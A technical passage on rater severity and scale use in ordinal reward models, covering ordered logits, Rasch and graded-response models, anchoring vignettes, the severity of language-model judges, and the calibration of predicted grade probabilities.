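Assigning responses to raters at random removes this bias on average, but differences in severity then look like noise. If severity has a standard deviation of 1 across raters, the standard deviation of the total noise rises from 1.81 to 2.07. An ordered logit measures distances in units of noise, so its estimated distances shrink by about 12 per cent. Learning one shared set of thresholds does not help, because shared thresholds can only absorb a shift that is the same for every rater.

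### What comparisons cancel

If one rater compares two responses, severity drops out. Write c for the rater's severity and a for how strongly the rater stretches the scale. The rater's impression of a response with score s is then a × (s − c), and the difference between two impressions is

a × (s₁ − c) − a × (s₂ − c) = a × (s₁ − s₂)

The stretch a remains, and it affects the strength label but not which response the rater prefers. Suppose two raters both see a difference of 2. One labels differences between 1.5 and 2.5 "better", while the other labels differences from 1 to 3 "slightly better". A loss that weights pairs by strength would count the first rater's label twice as much as the second's.

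Asking a rater to compare two responses cancels the rater's severity more completely than subtracting the rater's separate grades for them. In the table, the lenient rater's average grades differ by less than the strict rater's (0.21 versus 0.32) because the lenient rater's grades are closer to the top of the scale. Neither method removes differences in what raters value.

### A higher score or a lower standard

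Suppose one group of raters grades only coding answers and another grades only poems. Adding 1 to every poem's score and to all of the poetry raters' thresholds leaves the predicted grades unchanged, so the grades cannot show whether the poems are better or their raters are more lenient. Happiness surveys have an extreme form of this problem because each person grades only their own life.

Bond and Lang tested whether groups use the same reporting function, assuming that some common scale makes happiness normally distributed within each group. The test is impossible with three possible answers, because the data then give only two independent shares per group, which are just enough to calculate a mean and a spread. Any difference in answers can therefore be explained as a difference in happiness.

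A fourth answer provides one more share. Bond and Lang fix the first two thresholds at 0 and 1 for every group and calculate where the third must lie:

third threshold = (z₃ − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the standard normal quantiles for the shares of the group's answers below the first, second and third cuts. Groups that use the same thresholds should get the same result, apart from chance. A likelihood ratio test compares a model with common thresholds to one in which the thresholds above the second can differ between groups. If the thresholds are the same, the test statistic should be close to its degrees of freedom.

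| Groups compared | Possible answers | Test statistic | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men of different ages, within each of 12 European countries | 4 | 195 | 156 |
| Different years, within each of 14 European countries | 4 | 491 | 197 |
| 59 countries | 4 | 593 | 58 |
| Married and never-married people | 7 | 84 | 8 |
| Married people with and without children at home | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| Years with and without a disability | 7 | 23 | 4 |

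Bond and Lang rejected equal reporting functions in all six cases. For disability, they studied people who became disabled during the survey. The threshold for the top grade was 6.74 in years when these people were disabled and 7.73 in other years, which suggests that disability lowers the standard for calling oneself completely satisfied. If so, some of the apparent adaptation to disability is a change in how people answer.

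The test has a serious limitation in that it can detect only differences in the relative spacing of thresholds. Because it fixes two thresholds for every group, it attributes any uniform shift or stretch of the thresholds to the group's mean or spread. Responses A and B from the running example would pass it perfectly, because the same four thresholds fit both. But if different people had graded them, A and B could have identical latent score distributions, with a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1. The grades would then differ only because A's raters had thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 0, while B's raters had thresholds at −0.83, −0.50, −0.17 and 0.17.

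A rejection is also ambiguous, since groups whose happiness is not normally distributed can fail the test even if they share every threshold.

### Centring and straight-line corrections

Reward modelling has an advantage over happiness surveys, because several people can grade the same response. The simplest correction doesn't even use this overlap. It subtracts each rater's average:

centred grade = grade − rater's average grade

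Dividing by the rater's standard deviation also adjusts for spacing. Centring assumes that all raters saw equally good responses on average, and dividing assumes that those responses were equally varied. If the strict rater saw only the better response, centring erases its advantage. Centring is also imprecise for raters with few grades. If a rater's grades have a standard deviation of 1, the average of five grades has a standard error of 0.45.

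Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, addresses both weaknesses by fitting a line for each rater j on top of a finished reward model:

predicted grade = offset(j) + slope(j) × reward

A rater who happened to see good responses no longer looks lenient, provided that the reward model recognises them as good. Raj trained the reward model on preferences between responses that one person had seen, so severity had already cancelled. To handle raters with few grades, the method pulls each slope towards the average:

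adjusted slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of own slope)

The same method applies to the offsets. When a rater has given many grades, their estimates have small sampling variance, so w is close to 1 and their line stays close to the one fitted to their own grades.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting new scores was 25.5 points with one common line, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 with adjusted separate lines. The adjusted lines beat the common line once a rater had given five scores, while the unadjusted lines needed 20. With about three scores per rater, even the adjusted lines did worse than the common line.

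Because every line but one slopes upwards, the correction leaves almost every rater's predicted ranking unchanged. Raj found exactly the same accuracy on pairs with and without it. The predicted preference probabilities improved, which Raj attributes mainly to raters with unusual offsets. That explanation is puzzling, since a rater's offset cancels when one score in a pair is subtracted from the other.

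The method treats scores as continuous, which is reasonable for a scale from 0 to 100 but not for one with a few labelled steps. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, Raj's formula predicted an 18 per cent reduction in error, and the actual reduction was 0.5 per cent.

### Thresholds for each rater

An ordered logit can include severity directly:

P(grade ≤ k) = F(θ(k) + c(j) − s)

Here c(j) moves all of rater j's thresholds up or down. In a random-effects model, the c(j) come from a normal distribution with mean zero, whose variance the analyst estimates. As in Raj's method, this pulls the estimates for raters who gave few grades towards the average. The usual version assumes that a rater's severity is unrelated to the quality of the responses they received. In simulations by Taylor and colleagues, allowing for differences between raters made the estimated latent scores of the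 rated items more accurate.

For a reward model, this means adding one learned number per rater during training and setting it to zero afterwards. Letting the spacing between thresholds vary by rater requires a second number, a(j), which multiplies the thresholds. Giving each rater four free thresholds is riskier, because a rater who has never given a 2 provides no information about where their 2 begins.

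Psychologists who study tests and examinations have their own versions of these models. The many-facet Rasch model is an adjacent-category model with a term for severity:

log[P(grade = k) / P(grade = k − 1)] = s − severity(j) − τ(k)

When raters answer several questions about each text, the model also subtracts a difficulty for each question. This form assumes that all raters have the same spacing between thresholds and are equally consistent. Analysts in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as a sign of problems with the raters or questions, rather than a reason to add parameters.

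The graded-response model is a cumulative model that allows more variation. Applied to raters, it is

P(grade > k) = F(a(j) × (s − b(j, k)))

Each rater has thresholds b(j, k) and a discrimination a(j), which is low if the rater's grades depend only weakly on the latent score. A low a(j) can mean that the rater is careless or values something else.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies a many-facet Rasch model to human labels of AI output. The closest recent counterpart among reward models is Raj's, which uses straight lines. Afsharrad and colleagues' model of graded comparisons learns one set of thresholds for all raters.

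### Linking raters through shared responses

To estimate severity without assuming random assignment, these models need a chain of shared responses linking the raters. If raters 1 and 2 both grade one response, and raters 2 and 3 both grade another, the model can compare raters 1 and 3 even though they graded none of the same responses. If no chain links two groups, as with the coding and poetry raters, the model can't compare severity between them.

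In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) designed such a chain for 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 raters. Each rater answered ten questions about each of 26 comments. Twenty were ordinary comments, each assigned to four raters, and six came from a shared reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal. The estimated severities had a reliability of 94 per cent, so nearly all the variation in them reflected real differences between raters.

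That precision took about 260 labels per rater. Kennedy and colleagues also gave the severities to a neural network that predicted raters' answers from the text. Treating the answers as ordinal did not help at this stage. The ordinal network's predictions had a correlation of 0.841 with the comments' Rasch scores, compared with 0.843 for a network that treated the answers as unordered classes.

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes for the same purpose. In the method of King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon (2004), respondents grade themselves and also grade short descriptions of fictional people. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in those grades reveal differences in thresholds. For respondent j and vignette v, the two parts of the model are

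P(own grade ≤ k) = F(θ(j, k) − s(j))

P(vignette grade ≤ k) = F(θ(j, k) − s(v))

The vignette's score s(v) is the same for everyone, so we can estimate each respondent's or group's thresholds, and then s(j). This assumes that respondents understand each vignette in the same way and use the same thresholds for the fictional people as for themselves.

Reference responses can serve as vignettes for a reward model. The assumption that a rater applies the same thresholds to the vignettes as to other responses is easier to accept here, because grading a reference response is the same task as grading any other. The assumption that raters understand the vignettes in the same way is harder to accept. If a rater dislikes long answers and the reference responses are long, the model will estimate that rater as more severe than they are.

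| Remedy | What it adjusts | Overlap needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Severity | None | All raters saw equally good responses on average |
| A line for each rater | Severity and spacing | None, but at least five grades each | The reward model is accurate for every rater's responses |
| Random effects | Severity | Shared responses or random assignment | Severity is unrelated to the quality of the responses assigned |
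| Many-facet Rasch | Severity | A chain linking all raters | All raters have the same spacing and consistency |
| Graded response | Severity, spacing and consistency | A chain, with many grades per rater | All raters judge the same quality |
| Vignettes | Severity and spacing | The same references for everyone | All raters see the same quality in the references |

### How far people share a scale

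On average, people agree fairly well about what the words on a scale mean. In YouGov surveys from 2018, Americans placed "good" at 7.08 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and Britons at 6.92. But individuals can still differ widely when the averages are this close.

In Raj's results, allowing for each rater's offset and slope removed roughly 16 per cent of the squared error on PRISM, so most of the error came from something else, such as taste, noise or weaknesses in the reward model. Severity mattered much more than spacing, since adjusting only the offsets cut the typical error by 7.5 per cent and adjusting only the slopes cut it by 0.7 per cent.

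The slopes depend on both spacing and how well each rater agrees with the reward model. A rater who uses the whole scale but disagrees with the model's scores will also have a shallow slope.

Raj compared the offsets and slopes across six characteristics, including age, education and region. The only clear relationship was between gender and the offset, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. This fits Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding that differences in scale use are mostly idiosyncratic. Developers therefore can't correct for severity by adjusting for demographic groups. They need to record which rater gave each grade.

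### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and models differ in severity too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine models from eight developers the same ten questions about comments from Kennedy and colleagues' dataset. They used a many-facet Rasch model to place the language models on the same scale as the human raters. On this scale, a more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

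All nine models were less severe than the median human. Their severity estimates included −0.18 for GPT-5.4 and −0.76 for GPT-OSS 120B, so GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

A single severity does not fully describe a model. Of 90 combinations of model and question, 30 departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech", but they were mostly less likely than expected to agree that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four models significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS, it cut the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers by almost half.

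Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a scale to the models' answers alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916. But the thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. In a Rasch model, threshold τ(k) is the point where answers k − 1 and k are equally likely. If the threshold for moving from "disagree" to "neither" is higher than the one for moving from "neither" to "agree", then "neither" is never the most likely answer.

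The models nevertheless agreed with one another on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement can easily be high when thresholds are disordered, for example if all the models answer "strongly agree" for the same comments, "strongly disagree" for the rest, and rarely anything in between. Human answers to the genocide question also had disordered thresholds. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring answers.

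Models whose grades correlate about equally well with human grades can still differ widely in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human grades all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model graded an average of 219 points higher than the most severe. Replacing a model with a newer version shifted the grades by up to 133 points. Averaging several grades from the same model gives a more stable result but does not remove the model's severity.

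Trained human raters appear to differ much less in severity than models do. On a set of English essays, the two human grades differed by about 1 per cent of the scale on average, and the models' severities varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters'. The human figure could be too low if each set of grades came from several people whose severities averaged out.

The effect of the choice of rater depends on the task and on how a rater is defined. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7 per cent of the variation in grades. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) attributes 69 per cent of the variation in depression scores to the rater, defined as a combination of model, prompt wording, answer format and view of the interview. The study applied 880 such combinations to every interview. The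 choice of model alone explained 30 per cent of the variation.

### One latent score for people and models

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use an ordered logit to separate differences in scale use from differences in values. Human grades depend on a latent score s and one set of thresholds. The model's grades depend on its own thresholds and its own score:

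model's score = b × s + g · x

The list x describes features of the response, such as its length or use of bold text, and g contains a weight for each. The thresholds capture severity and spacing, b captures how strongly the model's ratings depend on what people value, and g captures how the model weights features differently from people.

Nobody observes s, so the researchers work backwards. They first obtain the model's probability for each grade, either from its token probabilities or by sampling 50 answers. They then find the thresholds and scores that best reproduce those probabilities. Rearranging the equation gives

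s = (model's score − g · x) / b

The last step is to substitute this into the ordered logit for human grades and fit b, g and the human thresholds by maximum likelihood. The fitted model can also convert a judge's grades into predicted human grades.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied the method to six language models on two datasets, one with grades from 1 to 5 and one with comparisons that allowed ties. On both datasets, all six models gave less weight to length than people did, contrary to the common view that language models are biased towards long answers. On the comparisons, they also gave less weight to creative and engaging writing and more to bold text. These differences were not significant for technical questions, although splitting the data also reduced the sample size.

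The weights show associations, not causes. They are also hard to compare between models, because each model's score is in units of its own noise. The weight on length was −2.05 for GPT-4.1-nano and −0.54 for GPT-4.1, but part of that gap may come from a difference in how concentrated the two models' probabilities are.

The method gives each language model its own thresholds but uses a single set for all the human raters. If strict and lenient raters graded different kinds of response, the human standard would contain the same bias as the pooled grades in the earlier example, and that bias would appear in g as the language model's.

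## Calibration of predicted grades

A model can rank every response correctly and still be badly wrong about how often raters choose each grade. Its predicted frequencies can also be accurate in several senses, and a model can be accurate in one sense but not the others.

### Three targets

The grade probabilities are calibrated if, for every grade, 70 per cent of the responses with a predicted 70 per cent chance of receiving that grade do receive it, and likewise for every other percentage. The threshold probabilities are calibrated if the same holds for the predicted chance of exceeding each threshold, such as getting more than a 3. The predicted average grade is correct if responses with a predicted average of 3.8 receive grades that average 3.8.

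The table shows the grades that raters gave to a large group of similar responses, followed by three forecasts, each correct in exactly one respect.

| Percentage of grades | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Above 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 4.3 |
| Forecast with the right share of 4s | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 3.8 |
| Forecast with the right chance of passing 3 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 4.2 |
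| Forecast with the right average | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 4.3 |

The reward determines which predictions must be calibrated. If the reward penalizes the probability of a 1, the predicted probability of that grade must be accurate. If the reward is the probability of passing a threshold, that probability must be accurate. If the reward is the expected grade, only the predicted average must be accurate.

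For a single group of responses, getting every threshold probability right is the same as getting every grade probability right, and it also makes the average grade right. But analysts usually check one probability at a time across many kinds of response, so errors can cancel. Suppose there are three grades and four equally common kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Forecast: bad, fair, good (per cent) | Raters: bad, fair, good (per cent) |
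|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 40 | 10, 50, 40 |
| 2 | 20, 60, 20 | 30, 50, 20 |
| 3 | 40, 20, 40 | 50, 10, 40 |
| 4 | 40, 40, 20 | 30, 50, 20 |

When the forecast chance of "bad" is 20 per cent, 20 per cent of the grades are bad, and when it is 40 per cent, 40 per cent are. The forecasts for "good" are also calibrated, so the model is calibrated at both thresholds. But when the forecast chance of "fair" is 60 per cent, only 50 per cent of the grades are fair.

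A model can rank responses well without meeting any of these targets. In an ordered logit with thresholds at −3, −2, −1 and 0, a model whose scores are all 2 too low still ranks responses perfectly. For a response with a true score of 2, however, it predicts a 50 per cent chance of a 5 instead of 88, a 73 per cent chance of a grade above 3 instead of 95, and an average grade of 4.06 instead of 4.81. Conversely, a model that predicts the overall grade distribution for every response meets all three targets but cannot rank responses, because its predictions are all the same.

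### Scoring the whole forecast

The ranked probability score rewards a forecast for being both calibrated and informative, and it takes account of the order of the grades. For each cut it squares the gap between the predicted chance of passing and what happened:

score = sum over cuts k of [P(grade above k) − passed(k)]²

Here passed(k) is 1 if the rater's grade was above k and 0 otherwise, and lower scores are better. Suppose the true grade is 5. A forecast with half its probability on 5 and half on 4 gives the grade a probability of 1 of passing each of the first three cuts and 0.5 of passing the last, so it scores 0.5², or 0.25. A forecast with half on 5 and half on 1 gives a probability of 0.5 at all four cuts, so it scores 4 × 0.5², or 1.0. The log loss is 0.69 for both, as shown earlier.

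Each term of the ranked probability score is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one, so forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected score. The earth mover's distance lacks this property when the model is trained on individual grades. If 60 per cent of raters give a response a 5 and the rest give it a 4, a forecast with those probabilities has an average distance of 0.48 from a rater's grade, while a forecast of a certain 5 has an average distance of 0.40. Training on that distance therefore makes the model overconfident. The first forecast has the better ranked probability score, averaging 0.24 against 0.40 for the second.

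The score weights every cut equally, which resembles assuming equal steps between grades. That assumption is less harmful here than in an average grade, because the true probabilities remain the best forecast under any positive weights. The weights matter only when the model cannot get every cut right and reducing the error at one cut increases it at another.

### What forcing proportional odds does

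Another common check is the calibration slope. The analyst fits a logistic regression to whether an event happened, such as a grade of 4:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds predicted by the model

A slope b of 1 is ideal. The predictions are too extreme if b is below 1 and too cautious if it is above 1. For example, if the intercept a is 0 and b is 0.5, events with a predicted probability of 90 per cent happen 75 per cent of the time. With b held at 1, a shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall.

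Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, used this check to study the proportional odds assumption that an attribute shifts the log odds equally at every threshold. They simulated patients with a few attributes and three or four possible outcomes. They generated the outcomes from a softmax classifier (multinomial logistic regression in statistics) in some simulations and from an ordered logit in others. They then fitted both models to 200,000 simulated patients, enough that chance hardly matters, and to repeated samples of 100 and 500.

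The table gives the typical error in the predicted probabilities for two of the scenarios, each with three equally common outcomes. In the softmax scenario, the averages of the characteristics were unevenly spaced across the outcomes.

| True model | Fitted model | Error with 100 patients, percentage points | With 500 | With 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Softmax | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
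| Softmax | Ordered logit | 11.0 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| Ordered logit | Softmax | 10.8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Ordered logit | Ordered logit | 8.0 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

With 100 patients, the ordered logit is about as good as the softmax classifier even when its assumption is false, because it has fewer parameters to estimate. With more data, the softmax classifier's errors nearly disappear, while the ordered logit's errors stay at about 7.5 points. The ordered logit still ranks patients almost as well. In the second row, with 200,000 patients, its chance of correctly ordering two patients with different outcomes was 0.738, compared with 0.741 for the softmax classifier.

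The ordered logit's calibration slopes in that scenario were 1.21, 0.75 and 0.86 for the three outcomes. In a harder scenario with four outcomes, the slope for one of the middle outcomes was negative, so patients with a higher predicted chance of that outcome had it less often. Slopes can exaggerate miscalibration. When the ordered logit was the true model, the softmax classifier's slope for the middle outcome was 1.38, but its predictions were off by only 1.4 points.

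The same simulations show that a model with good slopes can still be wrong about individual patients. Edlinger and colleagues also fitted a stereotype model, a softmax classifier in which each grade's weights are one shared list multiplied by a factor learned for that grade. Its slopes were almost exactly 1 in the uneven scenario, but its typical error was 6.3 points. Patients with the same forecast had different true risks, and the errors averaged out across those patients.

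The next analysis used data from 4,888 patients whom an Austrian hospital had examined for coronary artery disease. The models used 11 characteristics to predict five grades of severity. The table gives the calibration slope for each grade, corrected for overfitting, and the last column gives the ranking measure.

| Model | No disease | Minor narrowing | One vessel | Two vessels | Three vessels | Ranking |
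|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.694 |
| Ordered logit | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.693 |
| Adjacent-category, shared weights | 1.37 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.693 |
| Sequential, shared weights | 1.47 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 0.60 | 0.693 |

All four models rank patients equally well, but their predicted probabilities differ a great deal, especially for minor narrowing. Among the ordinal models, the ordered logit is much better calibrated than the other two with shared weights.

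The models that assume proportional odds never gave the middle grades a probability above a certain level. For an ordered logit, the ceiling follows from the formula. A grade's probability is highest when the score lies in the middle of its segment, and for a segment of width w it is then

2 × F(w/2) − 1

When the segments between thresholds are 1 wide, as in the running example, no response can have more than a 24 per cent chance of getting any one of the grades 2, 3 or 4. Predicting a 70 per cent chance of a 4 would take a segment about 3.5 wide. Because the thresholds are the same for every response, a reward model with segments this narrow cannot predict that nearly everyone will find a particular answer good but not excellent.

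A calibration check that refits an ordered logit to the original model's scores would miss miscalibration caused by a failure of proportional odds, because the check makes the same assumption. Its slope on the training data is exactly 1 however badly the assumption fails. Edlinger and colleagues recommend checking each grade or each threshold separately.

They also recommend the softmax classifier for predicting ordinal outcomes in medicine if there is enough data, partly because they believe the proportional odds assumption seldom holds in that field. The advice applies to reward models when the developer needs probabilities, but the case for it is weaker when the developer needs only a ranking.

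### Ordinal outputs in neural networks

Medical evidence on neural networks supports the same conclusion, though for a different reason. In *The leap to ordinal*, Bhattacharyay, Milosevic and colleagues (2022) used a seven-level scale to predict how well 1,550 intensive care patients would recover in the six months after a brain injury. They trained a multinomial regression, an ordered logit and two kinds of neural network on ten standard measurements. One kind of network had a softmax output, and the other had an output for each threshold on the scale, constrained so that the predicted probability of exceeding a threshold could not rise at higher thresholds.

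The two regressions and the softmax network ranked patients about equally well. The network with threshold outputs had significantly worse rankings and calibration curves. When the researchers used all 1,151 available variables, the softmax network again outperformed the network with threshold outputs, which was poorly calibrated at every threshold.

This result is not evidence against the proportional odds assumption, because the network did not make that assumption. Each threshold had its own output, so an attribute could have different effects at different thresholds. The constraint may have made training harder, because it used a function that is flat over half its input range, so some examples give the optimiser no gradient for a threshold. The networks also had little data, with about 1,240 patients in each training set.

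Both kinds of network were trained with extra weight on rare outcomes, which can itself spoil calibration. The weighted log loss is lowest when each predicted probability is proportional to the outcome's true share times its weight. If an outcome occurs in 10 per cent of cases and has nine times the weight of the alternative, the best prediction under that loss is 50 per cent. Developers who give rare grades more weight need to correct the probabilities afterwards.

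Adding variables improved ranking but worsened calibration. The chance of correctly ordering two patients with different outcomes rose from 0.70 for the best model with ten measurements to 0.76 for the best model with all variables. The best average calibration slope across the six thresholds fell from 0.98 to 0.84, and at the highest threshold it fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Bhattacharyay and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since few patients recovered fully. A reward model trained on few examples of the top grade could fail in the same way.

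### Learning thresholds during or after training

A developer who already has a reward model might prefer to keep it and fit thresholds to its outputs. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on graded comparisons with seven labels. They trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 with the fixed-margin, weighted and soft-label losses, froze the models, and fitted thresholds to their reward differences by maximum likelihood. The table compares the results with those of their symmetric ordered logit, which learned rewards and thresholds together. The error is the average number of levels between the predicted label and the rater's.

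| Method | Error on training pairs | Error on 448 test pairs | Exactly right on test pairs, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds learned jointly | 0.44 | 1.06 | 29.7 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted later | 1.61 | 1.73 | 12.9 |
| Fixed margin, thresholds fitted later | 0.99 | 2.18 | 16.1 |
| Weighted loss, thresholds fitted later | 1.32 | 2.67 | 10.9 |

The gap on the test pairs is far too large to be due to sampling. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that joint training is essential, but the later fits did so badly that something else is probably wrong with them. Judging by how often each label occurs in HelpSteer2, always predicting a tie would give an average error of at most about 1.7 and would be exactly right more often than any of the three.

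One likely cause is that the later fit could move the thresholds but not rescale the rewards. It used F(θ(k) − d), with the noise fixed at its standard size. If a frozen model's reward differences d are several times too large for how reliable they are, no choice of thresholds can correct that. Estimating b in F(θ(k) − b × d) would allow rescaling with one more parameter. The researchers also fitted the thresholds on the pairs that had trained the reward models, where reward differences are likely to match the labels better than on new pairs. Fitting on held-out pairs is the usual precaution.

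The three frozen models were poor candidates because their losses all distort reward differences, as described earlier. The comparison did not include a plain Bradley–Terry model, whose reward differences can be read as log odds. It therefore shows that thresholds cannot easily correct rewards learned with these three losses. It does not test whether joint training beats a well-fitted correction to an ordinary reward model.

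None of the reported measures tests calibration. They score only the most likely label, so a model that gives that label a 30 per cent probability scores the same as one that gives it 99 per cent. The ranked probability score on the same 448 pairs would be more informative.

### Language-model judges with the right order and the wrong scale

The gap between ranking and calibration is very large for language-model judges. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) audited 33 judge set-ups from six model families. The human data came from a survey in which workers rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. Ratings ran from 1 to 9, and 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. The test set had 4,501 ratings, one per response.

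All 33 set-ups ordered responses to the same task better than chance, and 25 agreed with the workers on at least 60 per cent of pairs, counting each tie as half an agreement. The best reached 65.8 per cent, only slightly above the 64.3 per cent reached by a simple regression on the words in each response, trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings.

The workers found 61.1 per cent of the responses acceptable. The judges' figures ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, which gave almost everything an 8. Most judges were too severe, scoring a median of 1.18 points below the workers. Opus and a fine-tuned Qwen judge had almost identical pairwise accuracy, although their average scores were 4.4 points apart.

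A correct average is not enough for calibration either. GPT-OSS-120B's average score was only 0.12 points too high, but it accepted 78.4 per cent of the responses. Its scores varied less than the workers' did, and many were just above the acceptance threshold.

Lyu and Thompson then corrected the judges with worker ratings, testing each correction on tasks not used to fit it. The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average bias. Isotonic calibration, which is more flexible, maps judge scores to worker ratings by fitting a curve that never decreases. The table covers the 32 set-ups that scored nearly every response.

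| Correction | Median error in average rating | Median error in share acceptable, percentage points | Largest error in share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Subtract average bias | 0.00 | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Isotonic curve for the rating | 0.00 | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic curve for the chance of acceptance | Not applicable | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Workers' average, ignoring the judge | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

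Correcting the average rating still leaves a typical error of more than 10 percentage points in the estimated share of acceptable responses, because good predictions of an average vary less than the ratings themselves. The workers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94. The best judge explained only 8.5 per cent of their variance, so its corrected scores have a standard deviation of about 0.57. These scores cluster around the workers' average of 6.97, just below the cutoff of 7 for an acceptable response. A judge with no information would therefore give every response 6.97 and accept none of them.

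Directly calibrating the chance of acceptance solves this problem, because the average predicted chance then matches the share of responses that workers accept. But the last row matches that share equally well without a judge, so a perfect match does not show whether the judge can tell which responses are acceptable.

The figure of 8.5 per cent is low partly because workers disagree with one another. Even a perfect judge of average opinion could not predict one person's rating exactly, and with only one rating per response, the audit cannot separate a judge's errors from this disagreement.

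Choosing a judge by how well it ranks is a poor way to get the right scale. Lyu and Thompson randomly split the test tasks in half 1,000 times, each time picking a judge on one half and testing it on the other. Picking by pairwise accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 points in the share acceptable. Picking by that error instead reduced it to 5.8 points and lowered pairwise accuracy by less than two points. Picking the judge with the smallest average bias gave the largest error, 17.3 points.

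A change that improves ranking can make comparisons between tasks worse. When the fine-tuned Qwen judge scored each response alone, it agreed with workers on 59.6 per cent of pairs. Showing it all the responses to a task together, with a worked example, raised this to 65.8 per cent. But the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096, and a similar drop appeared on a separate set of tasks. Its scores had become closer to ranks within each task, and five poor responses can produce the same set of ranks as five good ones. This loss of information is a serious drawback for rejection sampling from a pool of all prompts. However, the researchers found a clear drop only in this family of fine-tuned judges.

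### Why matching the overall distribution is not enough

Correcting a judge's average score takes few human labels. If the gap between the judge's score and the worker's has a standard deviation of 2 points, 100 labelled responses chosen at random estimate the average gap with a standard error of 0.2 points. That is accurate enough to remove most of the biases in the audit.

Quantile matching goes further and reproduces the whole distribution of human grades. It replaces each judge score with the human grade at the same percentile, so a score higher than 90 per cent of the judge's scores becomes the grade at the 90th percentile of human grades. It needs a sample of human grades and a sample of judge scores, but they don't have to be for the same responses. By construction, the adjusted scores have the same average, spread and share above every threshold as the human grades.

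They would also match if the judge's scores were random. With the workers' ratings from the audit, a random judge would accept 61 per cent of responses after matching, but 61 per cent of the responses it accepted would be acceptable, the same share as among those it rejected. The responses it scored 9 and those it scored 1 would both have an average worker rating of 6.97.

A judge with some information does better, but its matched scores are still too extreme. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, the average worker rating for a matched score is

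average + correlation × (matched score − average)

The best judge in the audit explained 8.5 per cent of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.29. Its matched 9s would have an average worker rating of about 7.6, and its matched 1s about 5.2.

More careful matching cannot remove this conflict. When predictions of the average grade are calibrated,

variance of grades = variance of predictions + variance of the errors

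Predicted grades that are right on average for each response can vary as much as the human grades only if they have no errors. An imperfect judge that gives each response a single score therefore has to choose between matching the overall distribution of human grades and being right on average for each response. A judge that predicts a full distribution of grades for each response avoids this choice, because the average of its predicted distributions can match the human distribution while its expected grades vary less.

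Quantile matching causes a further problem if it keeps updating the judge's percentiles during reinforcement learning. As the policy improves, the judge's scores rise, but the updated percentiles still map the typical new response to the same human grade, so the average reward stays flat. Computing the percentiles once, on an initial set of responses, avoids this, but the correction may no longer fit the responses that the policy learns to write.
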